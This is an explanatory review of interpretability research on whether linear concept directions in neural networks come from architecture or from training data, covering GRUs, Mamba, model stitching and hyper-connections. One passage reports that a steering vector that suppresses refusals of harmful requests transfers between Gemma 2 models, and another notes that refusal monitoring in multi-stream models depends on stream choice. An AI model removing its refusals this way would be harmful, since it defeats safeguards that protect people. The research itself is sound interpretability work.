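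A linear probe can read the first token from the sign, but not the second. In table order, the second token is a, a, b, b, a, a, b, b, so no single threshold separates the a's from the b's. Likewise, no single threshold separated the odd and even numbers when B was 1.5.

Yet adding 0.8 changes the second token from b to a in every sequence where it is b, turning "aba" into "aaa" and "bbb" into "bab". So an onion representation can allow steering even where linear probes fail, the opposite of the circle of weekdays.

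Csordás and colleagues tested real GRUs with this kind of addition. They learned a vector for each of 30 tokens and a scale for each position. To replace a token, they subtracted its vector from the new token's vector, multiplied the difference by the position's scale, and added the result to the network's state. An edit succeeded if the network then repeated the sequence with the new token in place of the old one. They compared these edits with linear edits, which replace the part of the state assigned to one position or to a pair of neighbouring tokens.

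| Numbers in the state | Linear edit, one position | Linear edit, pairs | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Even the smallest GRU repeated 95% of sequences correctly, so poor learning can't explain its lack of linear structure. With 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence only 1% of the time, and a small non-linear network did so 4% of the time. A probe that removed one token at a time recovered it 97% of the time.

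The likely reason is that 64 dimensions are too few to give each of the 270 combinations of thirty tokens and nine positions its own independent direction. An onion representation needs only 30 directions at different scales. Larger GRUs have enough dimensions to store each position in a separate subspace, and they do. The onion edit works on them too, perhaps because their gates also close in order as the sequence goes on.

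The result depended on feedback as well as size. When the researchers stopped feeding the network its own output, a GRU with 64 numbers in its hidden state still learned the task, but a linear probe could now recover 89% of its sequences. Without that feedback, the network had no token to subtract before decoding the next one. Both versions had the same kind of training data, the same cells and a linear readout, so a small change in how the network generates its output was enough to change how it stored the input.

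These results weaken the argument from addition. A GRU computes its new state as a weighted sum of the old state and new content:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ

where uₜ is the new content and zₜ is the gate, a list of weights between 0 and 1. In small GRUs the whole gate closed gradually, which gave later tokens less weight. In large ones, different entries closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own space. The same additive rule therefore produced both linear and non-linear representations.

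The linear readout had a limited effect because it only has to identify the next output token, so the rest of the sequence can remain in a form that no linear probe can read. But Csordás and colleagues caution that onion representations suit only sequences that a network recalls in order or in reverse, and may not occur in models trained on more complex tasks.

A follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), used real words instead of random tokens. Its LSTM repeated English words, which it received as sequences of speech sounds. Later sounds again had a smaller scale, but their directions also rotated steadily with position. Edits meant to turn a real word into a made-up one succeeded 72% of the time when they accounted for this spiral, compared with 63% for the onion edit and at most 17% for edits based on linear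 subspaces.

The spiral edit's success rate rose to 87% when Momeni and colleagues left out made-up words with three-sound combinations that never appeared in the training words. They tested only one network, with 128 units, so a larger LSTM may well store words differently.

### Recurrent networks with linear beliefs

LSTMs can also learn clearly linear representations without training on large amounts of text. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and transformers to predict tokens from small artificial processes with hidden states.

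Suppose a process has a hidden switch that makes it produce mostly 0s or mostly 1s. The best way to predict the next token is to track the probability that the switch is on and update it after every token. This probability is a belief about the hidden state. With three hidden states, the belief is a point in a triangle, and for some processes these points form a fractal.

A linear map plus an offset recovered these patterns from the trained networks' activations, with similar results in LSTMs and transformers. The fit was poor for networks with random weights, so training must have produced the structure. Riechers and colleagues conclude that the geometry is largely independent of architecture. But their map used activations from all layers together, so it can't show whether the belief was represented linearly at any particular layer.

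*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five such processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes ten. The trained transformer's activations settled into about ten dimensions, though more were available. Linear regression also recovered all five processes from LSTMs and simple recurrent networks, but these networks tended less strongly toward the compact arrangement.

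The plain LSTM's trouble with numbers therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to represent concepts linearly. In these artificial tasks, a network needs the beliefs to predict the next token. In ordinary text, the last digit of a number is only one of many weak clues, and an LSTM that trains poorly could easily fail to learn it. This again suggests that residual connections helped training more than they shaped the form of what the network learned.

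### Concepts in the recurrent state

Mamba and related models have a residual stream as well as a recurrent state. Each layer updates its state and reads from it as follows:

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, sₜ is the state, and yₜ is the result, which the layer processes further before adding it to the residual stream. A, B, C and D are matrices, some of which depend on the input. So the model writes to the state by addition and reads from it through a matrix, much as a transformer's layers do with the residual stream.

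Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for concepts in both the residual stream and the recurrent state. They measured how small changes in a state affect the final residual stream, and averaged this effect over 1,000 passages. This average is a linear map from the state to the final layer, where the unembedding can turn the result into words. Since the method doesn't train a probe on examples of a concept, it can't learn the answers from labels.

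Mamba-2 correctly answers a prompt about what lies north of the state where the Space Needle is located, and its recurrent states contain "Seattle", a word that isn't in the prompt. In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border", then returned at the last token.

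The researchers scored how highly each method ranked known intermediate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Mamba-2, the state did better than the residual stream on all six kinds of task:

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an intermediate step | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
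| Word associations | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The sixth task, which involves several languages, had a similar pattern. But not every concept stays in the state. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never reached the top 100 in the state.

Wang and Reid tested steering by inserting a word's direction into the state and asking the model to name the word. Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials, compared with 6 when they inserted the direction into the residual stream. Mamba-2 named it in only 4 of 99 trials and Mamba-1 never did, even though concepts were easy to read from both models' states.

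The models were worse at using an inserted concept than at naming it. If an edit changes Brazil to Mexico in a question about a country's language, the answer should become Spanish, but the models often answered "Mexico". On such questions, editing only Mamba-3's state produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing both the state and the residual stream never did.

In some models, the state is a matrix rather than a vector. For each token, Gated DeltaNet multiplies a column of numbers k by a row v and adds the resulting table to its state. If k is (1, 2) and v is (3, 1), it adds

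| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |

Sparse autoencoders break activations into a small number of learned features, which are normally vectors. Most earlier work on features in Mamba, including attempts to match them with features in transformers, also used vectors from a layer's output. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder whose features are tables like the one above, so that one feature can replace one update to the state.

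To test the features, Young replaced one update in a Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B with a learned feature. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the update did. In Mamba-2, whose updates have a different form, the figure was 88.1%.

A formula also predicted how a small change to the Gated DeltaNet state would affect the score of a later token:

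change in score ≈ G · (w·q) · (v·u)

The change to the state is the table formed by v and w. G is the share of the state that the gates have kept since that change, q is the vector that the later token uses to read the state, and u is the readout vector of the word being scored. The formula explained 98% of the variation in the effects of eight selected features. A feature in the state can therefore act like a concept direction, but only for later tokens whose vector q reads it.

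The formula failed on Mamba-2, however, and in a larger Qwen model the learned features did no better than deletion. When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same model with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the features closely matched the original ones. The successful replacements show that the state's structure is simple enough for such features to capture, but the particular features depend partly on the autoencoder. Comparing them is therefore a poor way to decide whether two architectures have learned the same concepts.

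## Do different architectures share a geometry up to an affine map?

If concept directions come from the training data, capable networks trained on the same data should represent it in much the same way, whatever their architecture. An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds an offset, should then turn one network's activations into another's. Researchers have found approximate affine maps between many pairs of networks. But in most of those pairs, both networks have residual connections and a linear readout, so the architecture explanation also predicts concept directions in both.

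### Plato's cave

The broadest form of the data view's claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues argue that images and text reflect the same world, and that networks trained on either will represent that world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

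"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows mathematically that a network that learns which observations occur together ends up, under idealised conditions, with dot products equal to their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. The theory of word embeddings has the same result. Networks trained on images and on text then have the same dot products for the same events, but only if every image and every sentence fully determines the event behind it. Real captions don't meet this condition because they leave out most of what a photo shows.

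Huh and colleagues measured convergence by giving vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and giving language models the captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's activation space and calculated the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

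Two networks can disagree about nearest neighbours even when an affine map connects them exactly. In the earlier example of two dogs and a cat, rescaling one coordinate, which is an affine map, changed the first dog's nearest neighbour. Networks can also agree about nearest neighbours when no affine map connects them. Suppose one network places four animals at 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 4 and 16. Each animal has the same nearest neighbour in both, but an affine map that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must send 3 to 3, not 4.

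### Correcting the scores for chance

Some of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems. The first affects measures that compare all the pairwise similarities in two networks, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). For unrelated activations, the CKA score grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, so wider networks look more alike. The second is that researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so they have more chances of a high score.

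Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance produces. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. A score of 0.4 with a τ of 0.25, for instance, becomes 0.2.

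Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. This measure has a much lower baseline, since two unrelated models would share about 1% of an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

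Even that agreement is coarse. In a set of 1,024 photos, the closest match to a car may be another vehicle only because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours compared grew along with the set, and agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable throughout.

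This weakens the claim that all models approach one representation of reality. The data view doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires agreement only between networks that learn from the same statistics, and captions rarely mention a car's pose.

One account ties convergence directly to linear structure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat each activation vector as a sum of attribute directions plus noise:

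h = A(z ∘ m) + noise

Here z lists which attributes an item has, m gives their strengths (∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry), and the columns of A are the directions. Only z is the same for every model, and the architecture and training affect A, m and the noise. In support of this, features from sparse autoencoders often matched better across models than the activations did. Common English words also matched better than rare ones, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√frequency. That fits the finding that OLMo represents a relation linearly only once it has been trained on enough examples.

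However, the formula and sparse autoencoders both assume linear directions. The results therefore can't explain why attributes have directions, although they suggest that models share attributes.

### Stitching two networks together

Affine stitching tests for a map directly. An analyst freezes two networks, runs the same inputs through both, and records the activations h_A at a layer of network A and h_B at a layer of network B. The analyst then fits a matrix P and an offset b so that

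h_B ≈ P h_A + b

New inputs pass through A's early layers, then the map, then B's remaining layers. If the combined network's loss is close to B's own, B's remaining layers can use what A's early layers computed.

The four words from the first example show what such a map does to a concept. Suppose P keeps the first number and replaces the second with the sum of both, and b adds 1 to the first number.

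| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| woman | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| king | (4, 5) | (5, 9) |
| queen | (6, 4) | (7, 10) |
| Gender direction | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe weights for gender | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

The gender direction changes, but it is still the same step for both pairs of words. A linear probe still works with new weights, because a weighted sum of B's activations is also a weighted sum of A's, plus a constant.

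An exact affine map carries over linear readability, whatever made the concept linear, and it carries over non-linear shapes too. If network A arranges the days of the week in a circle, network B will have a circle or an ellipse, or a flattened version if the map loses a dimension. A perfect stitch would therefore show that two networks share a geometry, but not why that geometry represents so many concepts linearly.

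Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching for image networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Huh and colleagues recount that a network trained on the object photos of ImageNet could be joined to one trained on photos of places and still perform well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) extended this to networks trained without labels, which matched those trained with labels. In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues found that a simple map can also match the representations of networks with different random starting points.

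*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched network's error in terms of how well the two networks' pairwise similarities agree, which connects stitching with measures such as CKA.

### Birdsong and random noise

A stitch can succeed between networks that have almost nothing in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then trained a stitch to turn each colour into a digit, such as red into 0. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task. The stitched network scored 100% on the colours at every layer they tried, even though the colour patches contained no information about the shapes of digits.

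Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with harder tasks. They used a stitch just before the final layer to connect a network trained on ten classes of ImageNet photos to one trained to recognise ten birds by their songs. The combined network sorted the photos into the ten bird classes with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own recordings. When they stitched clusters of random noise, which no network had produced, into the later layers of an ImageNet network, accuracy reached 100%.

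The stitch probably worked because the classes formed separate clusters. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an affine map can almost always send ten cluster centres to any ten other points. A successful stitch then shows only that the first network separates the clusters and that the second can distinguish its own classes. *Model Stitching*, by Hernandez and colleagues, reports a similarly surprising result in small ResNets, where late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another.

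These stitches were trained only to make the second network give the right answer, which is an easy target. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours direct matching, in which the map has to reproduce the second network's own activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* instead criticises standard stitching for ignoring which changes to the input leave each network's activations the same.

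### From small language models to larger ones

Direct matching on ordinary text is much less likely to succeed by chance, since one map has to work for millions of tokens in different contexts. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They minimised the squared difference between mapped and actual activations, and added a penalty for the two maps failing to undo each other. The table gives the loss on web text; lower is better.

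| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so every stitch preserved much of the information needed to predict text. GPT-2 Medium predicted text about as well from GPT-2 Small's activations as GPT-2 Small did alone. Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original models, but that overstates the Gemma result. The stitched Gemma model's loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, compared with 11 for the larger original model and 12 for the smaller one. An affine map captures much of the shared geometry, but clearly not all of it.

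Individual concepts transferred better than whole activation vectors. The researchers trained probes for eight yes-or-no tasks on Pythia 70M, then applied them to Pythia 160M activations mapped into the smaller model's space. On average, the probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply also transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, though they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Mapped sparse autoencoders performed worse than ones trained on the larger model, but training that started from them took 30–50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance.

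*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this pattern. It proposes that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map connects some layer of one to some layer of the other. The proposed reason is that both models learn features from one universal set, and each projects them linearly into its own smaller space. The hypothesis combines the data view with an assumption that features are linear.

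Bello and colleagues' best evidence comes from steering. They trained maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ten million tokens, then used them to transfer a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. In both directions, the transferred vector had about the same effect as one computed in the receiving model, although they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On most multiple-choice tasks about behaviour, the results of steering Gemma 2 9B with mapped vectors correlated strongly with the results of steering it with its own. They note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

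A second piece of evidence is much weaker than it seems. Bello and colleagues took 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from each model and used a linear map to predict the smaller model's feature vectors from the larger model's. They report a total error of about 114, which they consider small. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the whole set has a length of √16,384, or 128. The larger model's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so even unrelated vectors would explain 3,584/16,384 of the variance, or 22%, and leave an error of about 113. The match is no better than chance because the method pairs features by their position in each autoencoder's list, and that order is arbitrary.

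Maps between different transformer families are less precise. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tested 20 pairs of models, made from five "teachers" and four smaller "students" from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Granite, Qwen and Phi families. On held-out questions about common misconceptions, the maps explained about half the variance in the student's activations on average, but only 34% when both layers were three-quarters of the way through their networks. A rotation alone always did worse than predicting the average activation. The networks' geometries therefore match, at best, only after some stretching, which changes the angles between concepts.

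Inserting the teacher's mapped activations into the student corrected 14–50% of the student's errors on questions the teacher got right, depending on the pair. Each figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, which inflates it, just as picking the best layers inflates alignment scores.

The maps failed when Armstrong and colleagues trained them on verbal questions and applied them to arithmetic. Their R² was −3.83, far worse than predicting the average, which would score zero. They infer that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space. A simpler explanation is that each map had too little data. Each was trained on one activation vector per question for about 570 questions, which could constrain at most about 570 directions in a space of thousands, a limit that doesn't affect maps trained on millions of tokens.

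### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

All these language-model stitches join one transformer to another, and none includes a state-space model or a network without residual connections. Other stitches join convolutional networks to transformers. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment, also led by Jack Merullo, in which a single linear projection let a language model describe images and answer questions about them. The image networks included convolutional ResNets, which have residual connections.

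For state-space models, the best comparison matches individual features instead of fitting a map. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and both have a 768-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24.

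They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall together perfectly. To see how much the architecture mattered, they repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model.

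| What differs between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder's random seed | 0.81 |
| Autoencoder and transformer's random seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder and architecture | 0.74 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the transformer. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. Matches tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of 12 usually matched one near layer 8 of 24. The two models share directions even though their individual neurons showed almost no similarity. Results were similar for RWKV, a recurrent language model.

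This is strong evidence that the text determines much of what a language model represents. But the gap of 0.02 may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, and a larger search produces better matches by chance.

The closest matches were the simplest features, which respond to a single token such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Both models put each token's embedding directly into their residual streams, so they have directions for individual tokens almost automatically. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two matched features of this kind can share a theme but respond with different strengths to particular examples.

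Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate either, and counted pairs above 0.35 as aligned. The highest score was 0.41, so even the best pair disagreed on most of the tokens that activated at least one of them. The 99.98% figure is almost meaningless because they chose the cutoff after seeing the scores and had no baseline for chance.

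Steering gives a more direct test of whether Mamba uses such directions. Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose found in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) that adding the difference between two average activations, a method developed for transformers, also steers Mamba and RWKV. Wang and Reid's experiments showed that steering through the recurrent state is less reliable.

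### Pairs that share fewer parts

The architecture view can explain the agreement between Pythia and Mamba, because both have a residual stream and a linear readout. RWKV and every transformer in the stitching experiments also have both features.

| Networks | Residual connections | Linear readout | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller and larger models of one family | Both | Both | Same or similar |
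| Transformers from different families | Both | Both | Overlapping |
| Pythia and Mamba | Both | Both | Same |
| Lenc and Vedaldi's image networks | Neither | Both | Different photos |

The architecture can explain why two networks both use directions, but not why both have a direction for the same prefix or topic. The obvious explanation for that is their shared training text. The comparisons therefore favour the data view on *which* concepts networks represent, but do not show why the representations are linear.

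The oldest experiment in the table is the most informative about residual connections. Lenc and Vedaldi published it a year before ResNets appeared, using plain convolutional networks. An affine map could still join these networks, so compatible geometries can evidently arise without residual connections. The linear readout remains a possible cause, and the warning from Smith and colleagues applies to any stitch judged only by its accuracy.

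A better test would compare a network that has skip connections with one that lacks them. Ji and colleagues showed that vision transformers without skip connections can match the accuracy of ordinary ones, so researchers could train both kinds on the same photos and fit a map between their activations by direct matching. The baseline would be a map between two ordinary transformers trained from different random seeds. If the map to the network without skip connections predicted activations on new photos almost as well as the baseline, skip connections would have little influence on the geometry at that layer. Fitting a separate map at each layer would also absorb any rotation between layers.

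A poor fit would be harder to interpret, because the network without skip connections might store the same concepts in curved form, or it might represent them as directions and differ only in other details, such as background texture. Separate probes for each concept could distinguish these cases. To test the readout, researchers would need a similar pair in which one network ends in a non-linear readout, and they would need to compare the two networks before that readout begins.

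## Models with several residual streams

The language models compared so far add every layer's output to a single residual stream. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues replaced it with several parallel streams that exchange information through learned matrices. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then constrained those matrices to keep training stable. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that use the constrained design.

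If concept directions depend on addition between layers, a design that changes the addition should affect them. The constrained version is a weaker test of this than it first appears, because it preserves addition in the average of the streams.

### Reading, mixing and writing

A model with n streams keeps n activation vectors for each token, stacked as the rows of a matrix X. They all start as copies of the token's embedding. Each layer then updates them:

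X′ = H_res·X + H_postᵀ·F(H_pre·X)

F is the layer's usual non-linear function, such as attention or an MLP. The three matrices have different roles:

- H_pre contains one read weight per stream. It combines the streams into a single vector, which is the layer's input.
- H_post contains one write weight per stream. It determines how much of the layer's output each stream receives.
- H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams with one another. It replaces the plain copy of the input in an ordinary residual connection.

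With one stream and every weight equal to 1, the design is an ordinary residual connection. Most versions compute each token's weights from the streams themselves, so the mixing step is linear only if the weights are held fixed.

Extra streams add little computation because the layers stay the same width. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model with 1.2 billion parameters four streams, which added about 394,000 parameters and lowered its loss from 2.811 to 2.781. Learned weights on a single stream raised the loss slightly, to 2.819.

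Suppose a model has two streams, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and both read weights are 0.5, so the layer's input is (1, 0.5). Suppose also that the layer outputs (0, 1), the rows of H_res are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the write weights are 0.5 and 1.5.

| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| After mixing | (1.4, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.7) | (1, 0.5) |
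| After writing | (1.4, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.2) | (1, 1.5) |

Mixing changed both streams but not their average. The average changed only when the layer wrote to the streams, and it grew by exactly the layer's output.

### Why the average grows by addition

This happens at every layer of DeepSeek's version. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, require H_res to be a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. ("mHC" stands for manifold-constrained hyper-connections.) A column of H_res lists the shares of one old stream that go to each new stream. If the shares sum to 1, mixing moves the stream's content around without changing the total. The average of the streams, x̄, therefore follows the rule

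x̄′ = x̄ + w̄·F(H_pre·X)

where w̄ is the average write weight, which is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 in the example. Apart from w̄, this is the update of an ordinary residual stream. After L layers with outputs m₁ to m_L, the average is

x̄ = e + w̄₁m₁ + w̄₂m₂ + … + w̄_L m_L

where e is the embedding. Write weights in this design lie between 0 and 2, so a layer can't add its output to one stream and subtract it from another. A later layer can still erase something by writing its negative, as in any transformer.

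Layers can weight the streams unequally when they read them, so the average alone isn't a complete residual stream. With read weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the layer in the example would receive (1.8, 0.1) instead of the average, (1, 0.5). Its output can therefore depend on how the streams differ as well as on what they have in common.

Unconstrained mixing can break the rule. Suppose the rows of H_res are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the first column sums to 0. Streams of (2, 0) and (0, 1) then become (2, 0) and (−2, 1), and their average is (0, 0.5). The first number cancels out in the average, although no layer erased it and both streams still contain it. If that number represented gender, a linear probe on the average would fail, while probes on the separate streams would work with opposite signs.

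The unconstrained model that Zhu and colleagues examined had learned to cancel information in this way. Its four streams were dissimilar, and long-range contributions were often positive in one stream and negative in another, so they could cancel when the model summed its streams before the unembedding. After training, the word embedding contributed to most layers but not directly to the final vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest that traces of the current word usually interfere with predicting the next one, especially when a model, like this one, uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding.

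Unconstrained mixing can also make the streams explode. If a column sums to 1.1 in each of 60 successive matrices, the corresponding content grows about 300-fold. When Xie and colleagues multiplied together the mixing matrices of a 27-billion-parameter model, the largest row or column sum of the product reached about 3,000 without the constraint and about 1.6 with it.

The constrained figure is above 1 because the constraint holds only approximately. The model alternately rescales the columns and rows of H_res 20 times and finishes with the rows, so the column sums can differ slightly from 1. This has a limited effect on the average of the streams. Suppose the column sums for four streams are 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The new average weights the old streams by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which still sum to 1. Anything all four streams share therefore passes through unchanged, and only the differences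 between them can shift the average.

### Predictions for one stream, the average and all streams

Researchers could look for a concept in one stream, in the average, or in all the streams joined end to end. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek V4-Pro has four streams of 7,168 numbers each, so the joined vector has 28,672 entries. The two views predict the following under the doubly stochastic constraint:

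| Where the probe reads | Architecture view | Data view |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | Directions stay stable where mixing is weak and may move to other streams where it is strong | Concepts may appear in any stream, with no reason to favour one |
| Average | Directions stay stable over many layers, as in an ordinary residual stream | Common concepts have directions unless the streams cancel |
| All streams joined | Probes can read everything in the average, plus concepts that depend on differences between streams | The same concepts and shapes appear as in an ordinary model trained on the same text |

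Given enough examples, a probe on the joined streams should do at least as well as a probe on one stream or on the average, because each stream and the average are linear functions of the joined vector. Its success would therefore be little evidence for or against either view. It also has four times as many weights as a probe on one stream, so testing it on held-out examples is especially important.

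A concept can have a fixed direction in the average of the streams even if its direction in the joined streams changes from token to token. *Depth Memory* (2026) points out that each layer adds a rank-one matrix to the streams, like the updates to Gated DeltaNet's state. The matrix is a column of write weights times a row containing the layer's output. In the example, the layer adds (0, 0.5) to the first stream and (0, 1.5) to the second, or (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) to the joined vector. If the write weights are in the opposite order for another token, the same output adds (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, but both add (0, 1) to the average. A linear probe on the joined streams can handle this by using the same weights for every stream, which is equivalent to reading the average.

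If the linear readout shapes the directions in the last layers, those directions should be clearest in the combination of streams that reaches the unembedding, which may differ from the plain average. The original hyper-connections sum the streams, which is the same as averaging them apart from scale. DeepSeek V4 combines them with a separate learned component, Raschka explains, and the later V4.1-Flash uses weights that the last layer computes from its input.

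Steering also depends on the choice of stream. If someone adds a vector v to every stream, mixing leaves v intact because the rows of the mixing matrix sum to 1. If they add (1, 0) only to the first stream in the example, mixing leaves 0.7 of it there and moves 0.3 to the second, and the average of the two streams rises by (0.5, 0). How strongly a layer responds depends on its read weights, which the added vector can also change. Developers who use a concept direction to monitor a behaviour such as refusal would need to check which streams carry that direction.

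Both explanations predict that the constrained design will still have concept directions, either because the average of the streams is updated by addition, which preserves them, or because the training text still contains the patterns that produced them. Finding the usual directions in DeepSeek V4 would therefore do little to show which explanation is right. Not finding them would be more surprising, but it would be evidence against both.

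### How much the streams really mix

The constrained design may be an even weaker test than this suggests, since some trained models barely mix their streams. This may be because doubly stochastic mixing tends to make streams more alike. In the example, one round of mixing shrinks the difference between the streams from (2, −1) to (0.8, −0.4), 40% of its original size, and five rounds would leave about 1%.

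Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, suggest that models avoid this loss by keeping H_res close to the identity matrix, which passes every stream through unchanged. They examined DeepSeek's design and two variants in a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters. The largest entry in a row of H_res was typically between 0.9 and 1, and usually the one that carries a stream to itself. The similarity between streams also changed across the layers in nearly the same way as in a model with H_res fixed to the identity.

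Their proposed alternative allows negative entries but still requires every row and column to sum to 1. With three streams, for example, H_res could have −1/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 everywhere else. Streams containing 3, 0 and 0 would become −1, 2 and 2. The average is still 1, and the differences between streams are as large as before. Column sums of 1 are therefore enough to preserve the average, even with negative entries.

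Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found substantial mixing in the early layers of small language models but little in the deeper ones. They then trained models in which only every sixth mixing matrix could change, and fixed the rest to the identity. Perplexity on held-out web text fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in a medium-sized model and rose from 24.51 to 24.54 in a larger one. On a different collection of web text, however, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

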